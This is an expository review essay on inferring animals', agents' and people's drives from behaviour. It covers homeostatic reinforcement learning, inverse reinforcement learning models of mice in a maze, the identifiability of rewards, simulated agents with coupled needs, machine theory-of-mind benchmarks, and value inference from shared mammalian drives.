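Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned Hull's idea that animals act to reduce drives into a formula. They describe the body as a list of variables, such as water, glucose and temperature, each with a set point. Drive is the distance between the body's present state and its set points:

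D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the level of the first variable, h₁* is its set point, and n and m are numbers that the theorist chooses. Eating or drinking changes the levels by some amount K. The reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that if n and m are both 2, drive is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. A rat that is 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of food then has a drive of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16. If it drinks 2 units, its water deficit falls to 1 and its drive to √2, or about 1.41, so the reward is about 1.75. The table shows the reward from the same drink for rats with other deficits.

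| Water deficit | Food deficit | Drive before drinking | Drive after drinking | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3.16 | 1.41 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.24 | −1.24 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.24 | 3.16 | 1.08 |

The drink is worth less to a rat that is less thirsty, and it is a punishment for one that already has enough water. It is also worth less to a hungrier rat. Keramati and Gutkin count this effect of hunger in the model's favour, because one need often suppresses interest in others. Calcium deprivation reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus, for example, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. But the effect also makes thirst harder to infer. The rat in the last row is thirstier than the rat in the second row, yet it gains less from drinking. An observer who judged their thirst by how hard they worked for water, without knowing how hungry they were, would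 get the order wrong.

Rats work harder for food the longer they have gone without it, but a model that measures drive by straight-line distance doesn't account for this. If a rat lacks only water, a drink of 2 units moves it 2 units closer to its set point whether its deficit is 3 or 2, so the reward is the same. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive of a rat that lacks only water is the square of its deficit, and the drink is worth 8 at a deficit of 3 but only 4 at a deficit of 2. This fixes the problem, but a theorist who picks n and m to match what animals do is no longer predicting behaviour from physiology alone.

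Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points over time, provided it values later rewards less than earlier ones. Without that condition, the rewards along any path would add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. A rat that drank at once and a rat that waited until it was nearly dead would get the same total reward, as long as both ended up with enough water.

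The animal also has to judge what a drink will do for it before its body absorbs the water. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it estimates this from taste and other sensations in the mouth. In an experiment they describe, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For some animals, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and they began to peck it, stopping once they had drunk enough. For others, it delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach, and they showed no interest in it. A researcher who estimated rewards from the second group's behaviour would conclude that the yellow key had no value to them, although it relieved their thirst. The researcher could make the opposite error with saccharin, which animals work for although it contains no calories.

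Animals can also correct for a disturbance that hasn't happened yet. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature. When experimenters gave a signal before each daily injection, the drop became smaller over eight days because the animals learned to start warming themselves at the signal. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal but no alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. An observer who knew the set point but not the history of injections would have seen the animals overheat for no apparent reason.

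### Running the calculation backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward function behind observed behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) notes that Stuart Russell introduced the method with models of human and animal behaviour in mind, because it is hard to specify in advance what a person or animal finds rewarding. In an early engineering success, researchers estimated an expert helicopter pilot's reward function and used it to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

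The researcher lists the states an animal can be in, the actions it can take in each, and where each action leads. Every action has a value, Q, which is the reward it brings immediately plus the discounted value of what the animal can do next. The researcher also needs an assumption about how the animal chooses. If he assumed that it always took the best action, a single wrong turn would refute an otherwise good estimate. The usual assumption is that better actions are exponentially more likely:

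P(a) = exp Q(a) / Σ exp Q(b)

The sum is over all the actions b available in that state. Suppose a mouse at a junction can go left, towards water, or right, and going left is worth 2 units more. It will go left with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88 per cent of the time. If the difference is only 1 unit, the mouse will go left about 73 per cent of the time.

A researcher who doesn't know the values can reverse this step:

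Q(left) − Q(right) = ln P(left) − ln P(right)

If the mouse goes left on 88 of 100 visits to the junction, the difference in value between going left and going right is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The researcher can estimate the reward of each action itself by doing this at every junction and subtracting from each value what the mouse could expect to gain later.

A researcher can infer only the differences between values from the record. If a mouse goes left 88 per cent of the time, adding 5 to the values of both going left and going right wouldn't change that percentage. So when a mouse keeps returning to one place, the researcher can't tell from its path whether it likes being there or dislikes being anywhere else.

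Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, applied the method to *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm. They kept worms at a constant temperature, with or without food, and placed them on a surface warmer at one end. Fed worms move towards the temperature they had lived at, while starved worms avoid it. Based on the estimated rewards, the fed worms' behaviour depended on both the temperature and how quickly it was changing, while the starved worms' depended on the temperature alone.

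The same temperature therefore attracted one group and repelled the other, so an observer would need to know a worm's feeding history to predict which way it would go. The researchers already knew which worms had starved and analysed the groups separately. They showed that hunger changes what a worm finds rewarding, but they did not show that an observer could tell from its path that a worm was hungry.

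Yamaguchi and colleagues could assume that each worm's rewards stayed the same throughout the recording. This assumption fails for an animal that has time to satisfy its needs. Suppose a thirsty mouse runs to a water port, drinks and goes home. If rewards were fixed, the mouse should stay wherever the reward was highest, whether at the port or at home. If both places had some reward, it should wander between them and be as likely to head for water after drinking as before.

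Keramati and Gutkin avoid this problem by including the water deficit in the animal's state. The rule for calculating reward never changes, but a drink is worth less as the deficit shrinks. Researchers who record only where a mouse is have to let the rewards change over time to make up for the deficit they didn't measure.

### Four models of mice in a maze

Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, recorded mice moving freely in the dark through a maze with 127 nodes. Each recording lasted seven hours, and a mouse made about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour. Ten of the mice were deprived of water, and their maze had a water port at the end of one branch. They learned the route to it after about ten drinks. Ten other mice were not deprived of water and had no port. At least four research groups have since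 used the recordings to estimate what the mice wanted.

In 2022, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the rewards vary smoothly. They assumed that a mouse has a few "goal maps", each giving a fixed reward for every place in the maze, and that the importance of each map changes gradually:

reward of place s at time t = Σ (weight of map k at time t) × (reward of s on map k)

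For the thirsty mice they found two maps, which they called "water" (high reward at the port) and "home" (high reward at the entrance). For the other mice they found a map they called "explore". They had chosen gradual change because thirst, hunger and fatigue vary slowly compared with the time it takes to make a turn.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assumed instead that a mouse pursues one goal at a time and switches abruptly between goals. Their method, HIQL, gives each latent intention its own reward function, and the chance of switching depends only on the current intention. In the thirsty mice, they found one intention that led straight to the port, which they called "thirsty", and another that led back to the entrance, which they called "tired". The mice were usually "thirsty" early in a trip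 into the maze and "tired" later, and they switched from "thirsty" to "tired" more readily than back.

HIQL predicted the mice's choices better than Ashwood and colleagues' model, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that intentions change in steps. Adding intentions also improved HIQL much more than adding maps improved the other model, which supports this conclusion. But thirst could still change gradually. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, a drink becomes gradually less rewarding as the mouse takes in water, until going home is worth more than drinking again. The mouse's route can then change suddenly after only a small change in thirst.

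HIQL does not track how long the mouse has pursued its current goal, so a mouse that has just become "thirsty" is as likely to switch as one that has been drinking for some time. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, added history with a model called SWIRL, in which the chance of switching also depends on where the mouse is. They reason that a mouse near the port has probably just drunk and will look for something else, while one far away has probably been gone long enough to become thirsty again. The rewards can also depend on the last few places the mouse visited. SWIRL predicted behaviour better than versions without history, but tracking more places quickly becomes impractical, since two places already give 127², or 16,129, combinations.

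Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replaced this fixed memory with a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of everything the mouse has done so far. They first tested PRISM on a simulated agent that became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier. PRISM's estimate of when the agent gave up followed the hidden count of collisions. This is encouraging, since thirst and fatigue also build up over time. However, a model with a single fixed reward came slightly closer than PRISM to the true values for the agent's original goal.

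| Model | How goals change | Goals of the thirsty mice |
|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | Gradually | Water, home |
| HIQL (Zhu and colleagues) | Suddenly, depending on the current goal | "Thirsty", "tired" |
| SWIRL (Ke and colleagues) | Suddenly, depending also on location | Water, home, explore |
| PRISM (Sheng and colleagues) | Suddenly, depending on the path so far | Water, home, explore |

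In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) question whether behaviour divides into such distinct stretches. They argue that several tendencies can operate at once, as when a mouse turns while grooming its side. But when they model behaviour in the maze, they too assume that the mouse switches among separate strategies.

### Estimating intentions and rewards together

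A researcher who knew when a mouse was after water could estimate the rewards from those stretches alone. If he knew the rewards, he could work out when it was after water. He knows neither, so the models that use separate intentions alternate between the two. The procedure is called expectation-maximisation:

1. The program begins with a guess at the reward function for each intention.
2. It calculates how likely each intention is at every step of the recording, given what the mouse did.
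3. It estimates each reward function again, giving more weight to the steps where that intention is more likely.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the estimates stop improving.

Suppose a mouse on its way to the port would turn left at a junction 90 per cent of the time, and a mouse on its way home would do so 20 per cent of the time. Before the turn, the program considers both intentions equally likely. The mouse turns left. The probability that it was after water is then

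(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

When the program estimates the rewards again, this turn counts 0.82 towards the water intention and 0.18 towards the home intention. The models differ mainly in how they set the initial 0.5. In HIQL it depends on the intentions at neighbouring steps. In SWIRL it also depends on the mouse's location, and in PRISM it depends on the network's summary of the path.

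Ashwood and colleagues also alternate, but their program adjusts the maps while holding the weights fixed, then adjusts the weights while holding the maps fixed. They tested this on simulated animals whose goals they had set, and recovered both the maps and the weights accurately. This is good evidence that the procedure works when an animal chooses as the model assumes, but it can't show that mice choose that way.

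### How well the models predict

To compare models, researchers fit them to most of the recordings and see how well they predict the rest. The usual measure is the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the mouse did. It is negative, and closer to zero is better. Sheng and colleagues report −0.65 for PRISM and −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are natural logarithms averaged over single steps, as they appear to be, PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual choice a probability of about 52 per cent and SWIRL about 48 per cent. Guessing at random among four actions would give 25 per cent.

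The difference between 52 and 48 per cent is modest, and the comparison may not be fair. In the maze experiments, PRISM's network receives the mouse's location and the action it took there, and uses them to estimate which intention is likely at that step. The score measures how well the chosen intentions predict the same action. If the network also receives the action during scoring, it can favour whichever intention best fits that action, which would improve PRISM's score even if its account of the mouse's goals were no better. Sheng and colleagues left HIQL out of the maze comparison, so the scores don't show how much the network's memory adds to a model with simple switching.

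Even a fair advantage in prediction would not show that a model had identified the mouse's drives. A model could predict turns better because it captured a habit, such as a reluctance to turn back.

### Who supplies the names

The program returns numbered intentions, each with a reward for every place or action. A researcher then looks at the map, sees that one intention leads to the port, and calls it "water". This inference is usually reasonable, but it comes from the researcher's knowledge of ports and thirsty mice.

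The name given to an intention can imply more than the behaviour shows. Ashwood and colleagues called the intention that leads back to the entrance "home", after the place, but Zhu and colleagues called it "tired", which describes a bodily state. No one measured fatigue, and a mouse might equally go home to eat or because it feels safer there. "Explore" is even more doubtful, because Sheng and colleagues use it for an intention with no dominant destination and less decisive choices, and a thirsty mouse that had forgotten where the port was might behave in much the same way.

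Researchers also choose the number of intentions. Zhu and colleagues used a standard criterion that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for extra parameters. It favoured two intentions in the maze. In another experiment it allowed either two or three, and they chose three because these made more biological sense. They regard this freedom as an advantage because researchers can divide behaviour as finely as suits what they want to study.

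Sheng and colleagues chose three intentions for the maze, partly to compare their results with SWIRL's. In their figures, the score keeps improving with more than four intentions, although they argue that it levels off from four onwards.

| Number of intentions | PRISM's log-likelihood on held-out recordings |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 |
| 2 | −0.76 |
| 3 | −0.65 |
| 4 | −0.59 |
| 5 | −0.55 |
| 6 | −0.52 |

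The gains shrink after three intentions, but the data show no clear stopping point. If the network's input includes the action it helps to predict, each added intention should bring some improvement, because there are more to choose from.

Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to recordings of human-controlled robot arms and found four intentions, which they named "approach/depart", "grasp", "carry" and "idle". The arms had no drives, and the people controlling them were presumably not acting out of hunger. So finding intentions that are easy to name doesn't show that they correspond to drives.

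### What the mice without a port show

The ten mice that were not short of water come closest to a control group. Zhu and colleagues found two intentions in them as well. One was again "tired", and the other, which they called "exploring", made the mice linger in the maze. An "exploring" mouse was more likely to switch to "tired" at the next step than to continue exploring.

This comparison supports two of the names. The mice went home whether or not they had been deprived of water, so returning to the entrance doesn't depend on thirst. They also moved around the maze when it contained nothing to drink, so thirst can't be the only reason they explore.

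The comparison is weaker evidence about the "water" intention, because the two groups differed in more than thirst. The second group had no port to visit, however thirsty they were. To separate need from opportunity, a researcher would also have to put mice that weren't thirsty in a maze with a port, and thirsty mice in a maze without one. If the mice that weren't thirsty ignored the port, thirst would be the likely reason that the original mice went there. The thirsty mice without a port would test whether the name "explore" is accurate. They would probably search the maze for water, and a program that had only their paths might assign them the same intention as mice that were just curious.

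Another difficulty is that the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that left after drinking may have been just as thirsty as before and have learned that waiting was useless. Researchers could test this with a port that always gave water. They could also make mice thirsty in several ways, as Miller proposed for rats, and check whether each made the "water" intention more common.

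### Goals and mistakes

tsvibt left open how a person chooses among the many goals that would fit her past behaviour. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved in 2000 that behaviour alone does not determine the reward. As Zhu and colleagues put it, infinitely many reward functions are consistent with what an animal does. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere. An animal that gains nothing from any action can't choose badly, so all behaviour is optimal.

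Less trivial sets of rewards can also explain the same behaviour. Suppose one mouse gets a reward only for reaching the port, and another also gets a small reward for every step towards it and an equivalent penalty for every step away. With the right amounts, the extra rewards and penalties cancel out along any route, and the mice behave identically. A researcher could not tell from their paths whether a mouse enjoyed getting closer to water or only wanted to arrive.

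Researchers usually deal with this by preferring the simplest or least committal reward that fits. That doesn't help if the animal makes mistakes, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divided an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever procedure turns rewards into actions, well or badly. Consider a mouse that usually takes the shortest route to water but sometimes turns the wrong way. All of these explanations fit:

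- It wants water and sometimes makes mistakes.
- It never makes mistakes and wants to take exactly the turns it takes, including the ones that lead away from water.
- It wants to avoid exactly those turns and always does the opposite of what would be best for it.
- It wants nothing and simply has a habit of turning this way.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that explanations like the last three, absurd as they sound, are always among the simplest available. Once someone has described what the mouse does, each takes only a few more words to state. The first explanation needs an account of what mice want and how they go wrong, and may well be more complicated. A preference for simplicity therefore won't reliably pick it out, and the observer has to assume something about the animal that can't be inferred from its behaviour.

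The exponential choice rule is an assumption of this kind. It rules out a mouse that always does the opposite of what it wants, and it treats mistakes as random and rarer when they have worse consequences. But it can't separate how much a mouse wants something from how careful it is. In Ashwood and colleagues' model, larger weights make choices more consistent, so a very thirsty mouse that often takes wrong turns could receive the same weights as a mildly thirsty mouse that seldom does.

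An experiment that Zhu and colleagues analysed shows how a mistake can look like a goal. Thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the experimenters moved the water to the other spout once a mouse was choosing well. HIQL found three intentions:

| Intention | What the mouse did | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| "Exploitation" | Stayed after getting water, switched after getting none | 86% |
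| "Disengaged" | Usually stayed after getting water, chose at random after getting none | 64% |
| "Exploration" | Switched whether or not it got water | 56% |

Zhu and colleagues give each pattern of behaviour its own reward function, which implies that the mouse wanted something different each time. But it could have wanted water throughout and paid less attention while "disengaged". It might also have been less thirsty by then, or have been checking whether the water had moved. The recorded choices fit all of these explanations, and the choice rule favours different goals only because it assumes the mouse is always equally careless.

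### What physiology can add

Physiology can supply some of the assumptions that behaviour can't. A mouse that lost water and systematically avoided replacing it would die, so an observer can reject the explanation that mice dislike water and always act against their own wishes. The observer can also expect the reward for drinking to be higher the longer a mouse has gone without water, and to fall as the mouse approaches its set point. A reward function that stayed high after the mouse had drunk its fill would be suspect even if it predicted every turn the mouse made.

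None of the four maze models uses this information directly. They infer the change in reward from the mouse's path, or use its location as a stand-in for the time since it last drank. A researcher could instead estimate the mouse's water deficit from the timing and size of each drink, then use Keramati and Gutkin's formula to calculate the value of the next one. That would leave far fewer numbers to estimate from behaviour. The researcher could also test whether an intention is correctly named "water", because it should then become more likely as the deficit grows and less likely after a drink, even in mice whose recordings the researcher had not used.

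Brain measurements offer another check. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses mice exploring an arena with no food or water. The researchers divided the mice's movements into ten types, such as grooming and sniffing, and estimated how rewarding each was. These estimates correlated at about 0.3 with dopamine that other researchers had measured in the same mice. Dopamine neurons carry signals related to reward, so the estimates probably captured something real. But the correlation accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation and doesn't show which need, if any, made a movement rewarding.

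The link from need to dopamine is clearer for salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies Keramati and Gutkin's theory to dopamine responses that depend on whether an animal needs sodium and what it tastes. Here the researcher already knows the need and predicts the response, which is easier than inferring the need from the response.

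Knowing an animal's need also doesn't always distinguish its goals from its mistakes. A thirsty mouse that walks past the turning to the port may have forgotten the way or may be exploring despite its thirst. An animal may also not have learned what will meet its need. Dickinson and Balleine's thirsty rats, for example, apparently had not learned that sugar water would relieve their thirst.

Physiology helps least with the other two intentions in the maze, going home and exploring. Fatigue has bodily signs that researchers could measure, and if these increased before a mouse went home, "tired" would be a better name for that intention than "home". Exploring has no agreed set point. Researchers know that a mouse deprived of water for a day needs to drink, but they have no comparable way to calculate how much of the maze it still needs to see.

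## Artificial agents that have drives or infer them in others

The designer of an artificial agent can check whether an observer has inferred its needs correctly, because he wrote those needs into it. A researcher studying a mouse can't check his inferences this way, because the mouse can't tell him whether he has named its goals correctly.

An artificial need can be as simple as a number that falls as a program runs. The program gets a reward for bringing the number closer to a set point, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model. Through reinforcement learning, it tries actions and repeats those that bring more reward. Yoshida and colleagues describe simulated agents that learned to move their whole bodies because they had to fetch food to regulate themselves. They also point out that an agent with several connected needs may let one get worse for a while to meet another, as a body does when it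 runs a fever to fight an infection. An observer who looked only at the body's temperature would think regulation had failed.

### An observer that uses itself as the model

Humphrey thought that people understand hunger in others by consulting their own. In *PCT and Beyond*, Moore (2016) proposes a machine that would work in a similar way. "PCT" stands for perceptual control theory, which holds that organisms act to keep what they perceive close to a preferred state. Moore's machine has needs, such as energy for survival, which lead to desires and then to intentions. It searches for the action whose expected result is closest to what it intends.

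To interpret another agent, the machine searches through possible intentions instead. If g is the procedure by which an agent turns an intention into an action, the observer looks for the intention i that minimises

observed action − g(i)

where the minus sign stands for the size of the difference. The observer can't inspect the other agent's g, but if the two are built alike, it can use its own.

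Suppose a robot drives at 1 metre per second when it needs to charge its battery and at 0.4 metres per second when it is exploring. It sees another robot cross the room at 0.9 metres per second. This is closer to its own speed when it needs to charge, so it infers that the other robot needs to charge too. If a robot with a damaged wheel were heading for the charger at 0.5 metres per second, the first robot would wrongly infer that it was exploring. Thirsty people make a similar mistake when they project their thirst onto others, but the robot's mistake is caused by a difference between the two bodies.

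Moore gives an equation for inferring intentions but not for inferring the desires and needs behind them. Inferring those is difficult because different needs can produce the same intention. A robot might go to a charger for energy or, in a cold room, for warmth. Moore also suggests giving the machine social needs, which would give an observer more explanations to choose from.

An observer also can't tell from effort alone whether an agent has a greater need or cares more about meeting it. In a control system, the gain determines how strongly the system responds to a given error, and Moore treats it as a measure of how much an agent cares about meeting its needs. If effort is gain multiplied by deficit, an effort of 6 could come from a deficit of 3 and a gain of 2, or a deficit of 2 and a gain of 3.

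Moore's chapter reports no experiment with the complete design. Researchers studying why agents share food have since simulated one part of it, in which an agent attributes its own states to another.

### Agents whose needs depend on each other's

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, studied when an agent with needs of its own will feed another. They based their simplest simulation on experiments in which capuchins shared food through a mesh. An agent called the Possessor has food that the other agent, the Partner, can't reach. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low, and it then stays low until the agent eats. The Possessor can eat, which makes its own energy high, or pass the food, which makes the Partner's energy high. The simulation restarts if either agent's energy stays low for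 ten steps in a row.

Yoshida and Man set the Possessor's drive at −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when its energy is high, and −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, when it is low. The Possessor gets a reward when its drive falls. In two of the four versions, they coupled the agents' needs by adding half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low. The expected drive after each action is then as follows.

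| What counts towards the Possessor's drive | If it eats | If it passes the food |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own energy | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Its own energy and the Partner's | 1.55 | 0.37 |

If the Possessor passes the food, it takes a 10 per cent risk that its own energy will drop, so it should eat the food if only its own energy counts and pass it if the Partner's counts too. Yoshida and Man trained agents 20 times in each of four versions of the simulation.

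| Can the Possessor see the Partner's energy? | Are their needs coupled? | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| No | Yes | Passed food often, without knowing when the Partner needed it |
| Yes | Yes | Passed food more selectively, when the Partner's energy was low |

Seeing the Partner's need was not enough to make the agent share. The reward Yoshida and Man defined made this result almost inevitable, because an agent that gains nothing from the Partner's recovery has no use for information about the Partner. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about real capuchins, whose rewards were not designed.

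It is more useful as a warning about interpreting animal experiments. One Possessor saw the Partner's need and did nothing, as the marmosets may have done, while another shared generously without seeing the need. So sharing alone doesn't show that an animal has recognised another's hunger.

Two larger simulations gave similar results. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions. In the other, both agents could move around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Agents with coupled needs learned to fetch food for a partner that couldn't move.

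In these simulations, most of which Yoshida and Man (2024) had described in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, the Possessor had direct access to the Partner's energy or drive. The later paper added a version in which the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy from its expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed network calculates from each agent's energy. The Possessor knows its own energy and expression, so it can train a decoder to infer energy from expression. It then applies this decoder to the Partner's expression. The table shows how many steps the two agents survived together in the row of five positions, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

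| Use of the decoded energy | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| The Possessor only sees it | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| It only affects the Possessor's drive | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Both | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that started at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps, so a Possessor that only saw the decoded energy apparently let the Partner starve. Training the decoder clearly helped when the Possessor both saw the decoded energy and had it affect its drive. When the decoded energy only affected the drive, the intervals for trained and untrained decoders overlapped. An untrained decoder also helped, which Yoshida and Man had not expected and could not fully explain, so long survival alone doesn't show that the Possessor read the Partner's energy correctly.

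The decoder can work because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same network for producing expressions. If the Partner had expressed low energy the way the Possessor expressed high energy, the Possessor would have misread the Partner's energy level.

### Learning to predict agents from examples

An observer can predict agents unlike itself if it has seen enough of them. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict agents moving around small grids that contained walls and coloured objects. One part of the network summarises how an agent behaved in earlier episodes, and another summarises what it has done so far in the current one. A third part combines these summaries with the present scene to predict, for example, the agent's next move or which object it will take.

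Their simplest experiment shows how ToMnet learns from a population. Each agent chose among five moves at random, with probabilities that were fixed for that agent. In one population, agents nearly always repeated a favourite move, while in another their choices were more mixed. Suppose the observer sees an agent move left once. Standard probability theory gives the chance that its next move will also be left as

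(α + 1) / (5α + 1)

where α describes how mixed the population's choices are. In the first population α was 0.01, which gives 96 per cent. In the second it was 3, which gives 25 per cent, hardly more than the 20 per cent expected before seeing the agent move. ToMnet's predictions came close to the ideal ones, although nobody had given it the formula. How much an observer can learn from a single action therefore depends on what similar agents usually do.

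In other experiments, agents sought objects they found rewarding, and ToMnet learned to infer their goals. It also passed a version of the Maxi test, in which an agent's preferred object moves without the agent knowing. But these experiments did not test whether ToMnet could learn about drives. In the goal experiment, taking an object ended the episode, according to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023). So an agent could prefer blue objects to green ones, but it could never get enough blue objects and start to want a green one.

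Mao and colleagues also report the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger's objection that ToMnet needed 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant would have to see 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to learn the same way by that age. This is a good reason to doubt that infants learn as ToMnet does, but a weak objection to using such a network when examples are plentiful. *ToMCAT* (2025), for instance, adapts the design to infer teammates' motivations.

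Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, objected that earlier researchers had tested ToMnet on the same kinds of episodes they had used to train it. Their benchmark requires a program to apply what it has learned to new kinds of episodes. The program watches eight animations of a shape moving around a grid, then has to judge whether a further animation is plausible. The tests adapt the infant experiments to ask whether a program can recognise that:

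- an agent prefers an object, not the place where it usually finds it;
- another agent may have different preferences;
- an agent may settle for something else when it can't reach what it prefers;
- an agent may do one thing as a means to another;
- an agent that has been acting efficiently will take the shortest available route.

For example, to test whether a program understands that an action can be a means to a goal, the animations show a shape fetching a key to remove a barrier and then going to an object. If the barrier is gone, the shape should go straight to the object. Going to the key would look more like the earlier animations but make less sense, so a program that relies on appearance will choose the wrong ending.

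The deep-learning models that Gandhi and colleagues tested did not reason as infants do. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) instead uses an explicit probabilistic model of agents and their goals. This is closer to Moore's design, because the observer starts with an account of how goals produce actions. But none of the five tests involves a need that grows or goes away.

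More recent tests suggest that a model's performance can depend heavily on whether it reads about a situation or sees it. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) turns classic experiments from developmental psychology into written multiple-choice questions. Most of the questions are trivial for the most capable language models, so the benchmark is mainly for small models trained on as much language as a child might encounter. Two such models did better on several causal and physical questions when trained on more data, but their answers about beliefs still depended heavily on the format of the question.

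*BabyVision* (2026) instead uses 388 questions to test visual skills that people develop early. The vision-language models it evaluated, which accept images as well as text, did much worse than people. The questions don't test goal attribution, but the results show why a vision-language model's failure on Gandhi and colleagues' animations would be hard to interpret. The model might understand goals but fail to see the barrier.

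A model may also pass a written test only because it has read about the original experiment. A better test of drive-based inference might be to describe an invented animal that loses a mineral whenever it sleeps, then ask the model what the animal will look for when it wakes. If the description did not resemble a story the model already knew, the model could answer correctly only by reasoning from the animal's need.

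### People learning a robot's needs

People can also observe machines that have needs. Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training*, asked 28 people to look after a simulated robot called Reachy. Its three needs (hunger, thirst and curiosity) grew at different rates until someone met them. On each trial, the robot signalled its largest need by saying "bada", "paba" or "wada", and the person then offered it a cookie, a drink or a teddy bear.

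The sounds had no fixed meaning at the start. The robot had to learn which sound would get it the right object, and the person had to learn which object each sound called for. In some conditions, the robot made a different gesture for each need the person met, and in the others its gestures after correct choices were random. The researchers also varied whether the robot always used the sound that had worked best or chose a random one a tenth of the time.

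The robot scored 1 for a correct object and −1 for a wrong one. Converting the average scores to percentages gives these results.

| Gesture after a correct choice | Robot's choice of sound | Correct in trials 2–9 | Correct in trials 18–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the need | Always the best so far | 45% | 74% |
| Specific to the need | Sometimes random | 40% | 65% |
| Random | Always the best so far | 50% | 59% |
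| Random | Sometimes random | 48% | 63% |

By the final trials, people did better when each need had its own gesture (p = 0.017). The preprint gives an F statistic of 0.488, which is far too small for that p-value. The reported effect size matches an F of 6.488, so a digit is probably missing.

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but a person could do better without learning the sounds. According to the researchers' equations, the need a person has just met will be the smallest on the next trial, so they can rule out one object. Someone who kept track of when the robot had last eaten, drunk and played could often work out what it needed next. That would be drive-based inference, but the researchers did not report whether anyone did this.

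A person who relied on the sounds only had to learn that "bada" meant the cookie, which is behaviour reading and requires no thought about hunger. Researchers could test whether people do more than this by replacing the cookie with soup and the drink with a slice of melon, then seeing whether they still choose sensibly. The setup may also have held people back, since several participants found the task confusing or frustrating, and some complained that "bada" and "paba" sounded too similar.

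### Starting from shared drives or from stories

A machine that helps people has to work out what they want, but many goals can fit the same behaviour. In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay suggested starting with what people share with other mammals. They divided human values into what comes from being a mammal, what human cognition adds, and what thousands of years of social and cultural history add. For the mammalian part, they drew on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who argued that mammals share seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

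Such knowledge could provide the starting odds in Bayesian inference. Suppose a woman walks to a well where her neighbours have gathered, and she would be just as likely to go there if she wanted water as if she wanted company. Her walk then doesn't change the odds between the two goals. If a machine has information that she has been working in the sun all morning, it might start with odds of nine to one in favour of water, and the odds would still be nine to one after her walk. If she had just drunk a litre of water, the starting odds should favour company.

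In this example the starting assumption determines the machine's conclusion, so if the assumption is wrong, the conclusion will be too. A machine that was almost certain that people who have gone without food want to eat would conclude that a hunger striker was ill, and it would need a lot of evidence to revise that conclusion.

Drives also differ from values. A hungry person on a diet may want help to avoid eating, and an angry person may later be glad that nobody helped him take revenge. Mammalian drives are only the first of three parts in Sarma and Hay's proposal, but people disagree most about matters that belong to the other two. Those are the matters on which a machine would most need help, and the proposal offers the least help with them.

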